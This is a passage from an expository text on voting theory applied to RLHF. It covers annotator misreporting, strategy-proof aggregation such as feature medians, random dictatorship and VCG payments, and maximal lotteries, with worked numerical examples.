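Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found another weakness of maximal lotteries, which can favour a model that does very badly on some tasks or for some groups of people. They propose *robust lotteries*, which choose the probabilities to do as well as possible under the worst-case change in the mix of voters or tasks. On large datasets this produced a stable set of top models. A leaderboard using this method would not give visitors a single best model or a ranking of the other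 300.

Any method that uses only the totals for each pair also loses information about which preferences occur together in a visitor's ranking. Suppose that half of the visitors rank four models a, b, c, d and the other half rank them d, c, b, a. Every contest ends in a tie, as it would if half ranked them b, a, d, c and the other half c, d, a, b. Recommending a and d would give every visitor their favourite in the first case but no visitor their favourite in the second. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) makes the same point with six models and argues that a large group with similar tastes should have a model it likes near the top.

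## Collecting feedback from annotators who may misreport

A company with a model on a public leaderboard has an obvious reason to want dishonest votes. Annotators paid to compare a chatbot's answers have a weaker reason, since they earn the same whichever answer they choose and each contributes only a little of the data. They have more reason to lie if there are few of them, if they belong to a group that promotes a cause, or if the result will affect them.

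Papers that propose defences mostly assume such lying rather than document it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raise the possibility that annotators misreport to promote narratives they favour. Fujisawa (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, reports many mislabelled comparisons in a well-known Anthropic dataset, but carelessness could explain these as easily as strategy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that annotators often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot. If so, a rule that rewards honesty would do little good, because annotators would often have no true preference to report.

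This is weak evidence that annotators lie strategically. The results below describe what they could do if they cared about the outcome and understood how to change it.

### How far one annotator can move the result

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, each of k annotators makes n comparisons that the developer has chosen in advance. Every answer has d known features, such as how thorough or how friendly it is. An annotator's value for an answer is a weighted sum of its features,

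value = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d,

and the weights differ from person to person. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. To lie, she picks a false set of weights and makes all her comparisons as if they were her own. She cares about what the trained chatbot does, and the developer wants the highest average value across annotators.

The standard reward model does not account for who made each comparison. Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that estimate each annotator's preferences separately. One of these, Pessimistic Social Welfare, is designed to find the answers with the highest total value. In their example, annotator 1 cares only about one feature, such as thoroughness, and annotator 2 only about another, such as friendliness. Answer a scores 0.5 on both, while b scores 0.75 on thoroughness and 0 on friendliness.

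| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 1, pretending to dislike friendliness | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie makes b win, which raises annotator 1's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves annotator 2 with a value of 0. Voters use the same tactic under score voting when they grade a rival lower than they think it deserves. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to do as well as possible for the worst-off annotator.

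A single liar can do far more damage. Suppose that ten annotators value a at about 1 and b at 0, while an eleventh values a at 0 and b at only 0.01. Answer b also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about, such as rhyme. The eleventh annotator makes her comparisons as if she cared about rhyme ten times as strongly as each of the others cares about a. The estimated total for b is then slightly higher than the total for a, so b wins, and the annotators' real total falls from about 10 to 0.01.

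She does this by being consistent. An honest annotator who values a at 1 and b at 0 picks a about 73 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. The liar picks b more than 99.9 per cent of the time, which the method counts as a very strong preference. The example therefore works only if one person can claim a preference ten times as strong as anybody else's. If the developer capped every annotator's weights at the honest annotators' level, her lie would count for about 1 against their 10.

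### The price of complete honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case, where k is the number of annotators.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If every answer has a feature of its own, annotators can hold any ranking, so choosing an answer is equivalent to an election. A strategy-proof method that always picks a definite answer must then either have a dictator or exclude all but two answers. Suppose annotator 1 is the dictator. She values her favourite at 1 and her second choice at just under 1. Everyone else values her second choice at 1 and her favourite at almost nothing. The method picks her favourite, for a total value of about 1, when her second choice would have given almost k.

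With a hundred annotators, that is 1 per cent of the possible value. More data does not help, because the problem would remain even if the developer knew every reported weight exactly. But this is the worst case, in which a dictator decides a question that hardly matters to her. The result does not show that a method that gives annotators no reason to misreport would lose 99 per cent of the value with ordinary annotators.

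### A median for each feature

The researchers avoid this result by assuming that the chatbot can adjust each feature independently of the others. It can be as thorough as possible and as curt as possible, or any other combination. Their method, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

- estimate each annotator's weights from her own comparisons (the MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best fits them);
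- work out a range of weights that probably contains the ones she reported;
- take the median across annotators for each feature, for every combination of weights within those ranges;
- choose the chatbot that does best if the least favourable of these medians is the right one.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the chatbot would have as much of a feature as possible if the feature's median weight was positive, and as little as possible if it was negative. With an odd number of annotators, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who likes friendliness cannot make the chatbot friendlier by exaggerating, for the same reason that a voter in a left-right election cannot pull the median towards her by exaggerating her position.

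Estimation errors weaken this protection. Suppose an annotator likes friendliness only slightly, so that she picks the friendlier of two answers 52.5 per cent of the time. In a hundred comparisons she might easily pick it only 48 times and appear to dislike it. She can prevent this by always picking the friendlier answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such exaggeration does not harm the result, because it makes the estimated sign more reliable. With high probability, the most an annotator can gain by lying is

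C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The number κ is large if her comparisons give little information about some feature that the chatbot might vary. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons from her.

The average value falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to √(d log(k/δ)/k) and shrinks as the number of annotators, k, grows. The second is proportional to k × √((d + log(k/δ))/n), so it grows with k unless the number of comparisons per annotator, n, also increases. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term roughly steady, or about eight times as many in total.

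Kleine Buening and colleagues state in the abstract of their NeurIPS version that the method converges to the best possible chatbot as the numbers of annotators and comparisons increase. This can fail when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators give friendliness a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it −5. The median stays at 1 however many annotators join, but the average is −1.4. The method therefore makes the chatbot as friendly as possible, although making it as unfriendly as possible would maximise total value. The proof in the March 2025 draft treats the median and the average as converging, which they do if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average.

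The assumption that features are independent is also strong, since a very thorough answer can hardly be very short. Suppose the earlier answers a and b are the only two available.

| Annotator | Weight on thoroughness | Weight on friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, a is worth 0.45 and b is worth 0.375, so a wins. Annotator 1 prefers b, which is worth 0.75 to her, while a is worth 0.70. If she claims to dislike friendliness, the median weight on it falls to 0 and b wins. Taking the median weight for each feature therefore guarantees honesty only when the chatbot does not have to trade one feature for another. The March 2025 draft contains no experiments showing how much this matters in practice.

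### Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance

Chatbots often answer the same question differently each time, so a rule for choosing their behaviour could use chance. Gibbard examined such rules in 1977. Voters rank the options without ties, and the rule uses their rankings to assign each option a probability. A voter judges these probabilities by the average value she can expect from them. The rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever raise that average by lying about her ranking, whatever values she attaches to the options, provided they fit her true ranking.

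Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof voting rule that involves chance is equivalent to choosing at random, with fixed odds, among simpler rules. Each simpler rule either depends on only one voter's ballot or allows only two particular options to win. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a version of this theorem to extend their result to methods that involve chance.

One strategy-proof rule draws two options and one voter at random, then picks whichever of the two she prefers. Lying can only make the rule pick the option she likes less. In the five-voter Borda election, where three voters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, this rule elects a in 6 of the 15 possible draws, b in 7 and c in 2. These counts equal the options' Borda scores. The Borda count is therefore strategy-proof if each option's chance of winning is proportional to its score, instead of the highest score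 winning outright.

The drawback is that poor options still have some chance of winning. Even if every voter put b first, b would win only two thirds of the time, because one pair in three leaves it out. Suppose we also require unanimity, meaning that an option everybody ranks first must win for certain. With at least three options, this excludes any rule under which only x and y can win, because everyone might put z first. A rule that depends on one voter's ballot must always pick her favourite, because everyone else might also rank it first and the rule ignores their ballots. The only rule left is a *random dictatorship*, which draws one voter with fixed odds and elects her favourite.

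A voter under a random dictatorship has no reason to lie. If the draw picks her, she gets her favourite, and otherwise her ballot has no effect. In the five-voter election, if each voter is equally likely to be drawn, a wins 60 per cent of the time and b 40 per cent, whether or not c stands. In general, removing an option that has no chance of winning does not change the other options' chances, which is contraction consistency adapted to lotteries. Luce's condition can still fail, because when an option that some voters rank first drops out, its chance of winning passes to their second choices, and this may change the odds between the remaining options.

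Groups can still gain by lying. Suppose each of two voters values her own favourite at 1, a shared second choice at 0.9 and the other's favourite at 0. Honest ballots give each voter an average of 0.5. If both name the shared second choice, it wins for certain and each gets 0.9. But a voter who expects the other to keep to this agreement can get an average of 0.95 by naming her own favourite instead.

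### Training a model to act like a random annotator

A developer need not hold an actual lottery. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to build a random dictatorship into a single model. They also describe preferences by weighted features, but leave aside the problem of estimating the weights. A deployed model receives a series of queries, each with two possible answers. Its *impact* is a list with one number for each feature, found by averaging over all queries

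(features of the first answer − features of the second) × (chance of giving the first − ½).

Multiplying the entries in this list by a person's weights and adding them up gives her benefit from the model, compared with tossing a coin on every query. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they answer particular queries differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the impact of a random dictatorship exactly, or in extreme cases as closely as one likes. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the first answer to a query and 40 per cent prefer the second. A model that scores the first answer about 0.41 higher than the second gives it 60 per cent of the time, which matches the probability that a randomly drawn person would choose it.

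In this setting, random dictatorship and a majority vote on each query are both strategy-proof and unanimous. Under the majority vote, an annotator's benefits from separate queries add up, so an annotator gains nothing by misreporting, for the same reason as in Storcken's separate votes on pairs. Gibbard's theorem does not apply, because it covers only rules that are strategy-proof for a much wider range of preferences.

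Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, in ordinary RLHF, a standard reward model has the same impact as answering each query by asking a randomly chosen annotator, if the queries in deployment resemble those in training. Asking a random annotator is strategy-proof if annotators always choose the answer they prefer. But standard reward models also rank answers by Borda score, and in the five-annotator example two annotators could get answer a ranked first by falsely claiming to prefer c to b.

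Both results are correct because they concern different uses of the scores. Suppose that the chatbot must choose between two randomly drawn answers and does so with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. The lie then has this effect:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses if all are honest | 40% | 47% | 13% |
| Share after two a-supporters put c above b | 40% | 33% | 27% |

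The two annotators who lie get their favourite answer no more often and their least preferred answer twice as often. Lying helps them only if the developer then tunes the chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer nearly every time. Strong tuning comes close to doing this, so the theorem gives developers who use it little assurance that annotators will report honestly.

Even without such tuning, an annotator whose honest choices are sometimes inconsistent can gain by pretending to be surer than she is. If she would honestly pick the first answer 73 per cent of the time, picking it every time makes the model give that answer more often. The incentive disappears as her honest choices become more consistent.

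### What random dictatorship costs

If each of k annotators values her favourite answer at 1 and no answer below 0, a random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best total value. Any favourite it picks has a total value of at least 1, and no answer can have a total above k. This matches the limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues proved, so no strategy-proof method has a better guarantee under these conditions.

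The loss has no limit if some people care much more than others. Suppose nine people prefer the first answer to a query by 1 point each, and one person prefers the second by 10. The second is better overall by 1 point, but a random dictatorship picks the first 90 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such conflicts can reduce the benefit of a random dictatorship to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible.

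They then estimated how much benefit random dictatorship loses, using people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The last dataset included 2,387 annotators. In all four, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible benefit, and it lost less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on whether each feature should count for or against an option but differed over how much. People disagreed more about direction in the other two.

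Some annotators in the chatbot dataset would still have been better off with a coin toss, as was also true under ordinary RLHF and under the model that maximised total benefit. The comparison treats the recorded choices as honest, so it estimates the loss from using random dictatorship but doesn't measure how much harm lying would do under the alternatives.

### Maximal lotteries

If 51 per cent of people rank an answer first, a random dictatorship has only a 51 per cent chance of choosing it, even if everyone else ranks it second. A maximal lottery would always choose it. In 2025 Maura-Rivero and colleagues proposed using maximal lotteries to align chatbots.

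Let m(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery that gives each option x a probability p(x) is *maximal* if, for every option y,

the sum over all x of p(x) × m(x, y) ≥ 0.

So no rival beats the lottery's choice more than half the time, and a Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1.

Maximal lotteries satisfy the same version of contraction consistency as random dictatorships. If an option with zero probability is removed, the inequality still holds for all the others, so the lottery remains maximal. Removing an option with positive probability can change the result.

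By Gibbard's theorem, they are not strategy-proof, because they are unanimous but not random dictatorships. A lie can work in the earlier Condorcet cycle, where 35 of the hundred voters rank the options x, y, z; 33 rank them y, z, x; and 32 rank them z, x, y. Suppose some of the 33 report z, y, x.

| Voters who misreport | Chance of x | Chance of y | Chance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 30% | 34% |
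| 5 | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| 17 | 3% | 45% | 52% |

The liars move their favourite, y, down to second place, and its chance of winning rises. This weakens y's majority over z, so the lottery gives less weight to x, which is mainly useful for beating y. Since x is their last choice, the liars gain however strongly they prefer one option to another.

### Charging annotators for their influence

Payments can give annotators a reason to report honestly while still letting the developer choose the answer with the highest total value. Several researchers have adapted an auction method known as VCG, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each annotator states how much money each answer is worth to her, and the developer picks the answer with the highest total. The developer then charges each annotator for the loss her participation causes the others.

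Suppose Ann values answer a at 10, while Ben and Cem value b at 7 and 2. All their other values are 0. Answer a wins 10 to 9, and Ann pays 9, the amount Ben and Cem would have received from b. If Ben claims that b is worth 20 to him, b wins. But Ann and Cem would have received 10 from a without him, and they receive only 2 from b. Ben pays the difference of 8 for an answer worth 7 to him.

In general, an annotator's value minus her charge equals everyone's total value, with her own true value counted, minus an amount she cannot affect. She therefore wants the developer to maximise that total, and an honest report achieves this. The winner also satisfies contraction consistency, because removing a losing answer does not change the other answers' totals. Unlike voters under score voting, an annotator has no reason to change her reported values when the list of answers changes.

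This protection does not extend to groups. If Ben and Cem both claim that b is worth 20, b wins and neither pays anything, because b would still have won if either one of them had been absent. People with more money can also state higher values for the same preference. To calculate the payments, the developer must work out which chatbot would have been best without each annotator, which could mean repeating some of the training. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

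Researchers have trained neural networks to set the charges in complex auctions. During training, they penalise *regret*, the most that a bidder could have gained by lying. An and Du warn that the search for profitable lies may miss the best ones, so regret can look low in training even when a bidder who searches harder could still gain by lying. Some networks are designed so that bidders can never gain by lying, but this restricts the rules they can learn.

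Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan suggest giving more weight over time to annotators who prove accurate. This suits questions with a right answer better than matters of taste.

### Choosing a design

The table assumes that other annotators' reports stay fixed and that only one person considers lying.

| Design | Independence | Can lying pay? | Assumptions about preferences | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
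| Standard reward model, highest score wins | Neither Arrow's IIA nor contraction consistency | Yes | One set of scores fits everybody | Majority preferences and strength of preference |
| Median for each feature | Contraction consistency, if estimated weights stay fixed | Slightly, because of estimation errors; more if features conflict | Weighted features that the chatbot can vary independently | Strength of preference |
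| Random dictatorship | Contraction consistency for lotteries | No | None beyond judging lotteries by average value | Compromises that many people rank second |
| Majority vote on each query | Arrow's IIA for each pair of answers | No | Benefits from separate queries add up | Strength of preference |
| Maximal lottery | Contraction consistency for lotteries | Yes | None, since majorities are enough | Honest incentives and strength of preference |
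| VCG charges | Contraction consistency, if money values stay fixed | No | Everyone can express values in money and pay | Equal influence for rich and poor |

Even when annotators cannot gain by lying, a group of them may gain by recruiting more members. If a group supplies 10 of 100 annotators, a random dictatorship with equal odds follows its wishes 10 per cent of the time. If it signs up 25 more, this rises to 28 per cent, even if they all answer honestly. The developer could instead fix the group's total weight in advance, but would then have to decide which groups count and how much. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that in ordinary RLHF, this is already decided implicitly by who joins the pool of annotators.
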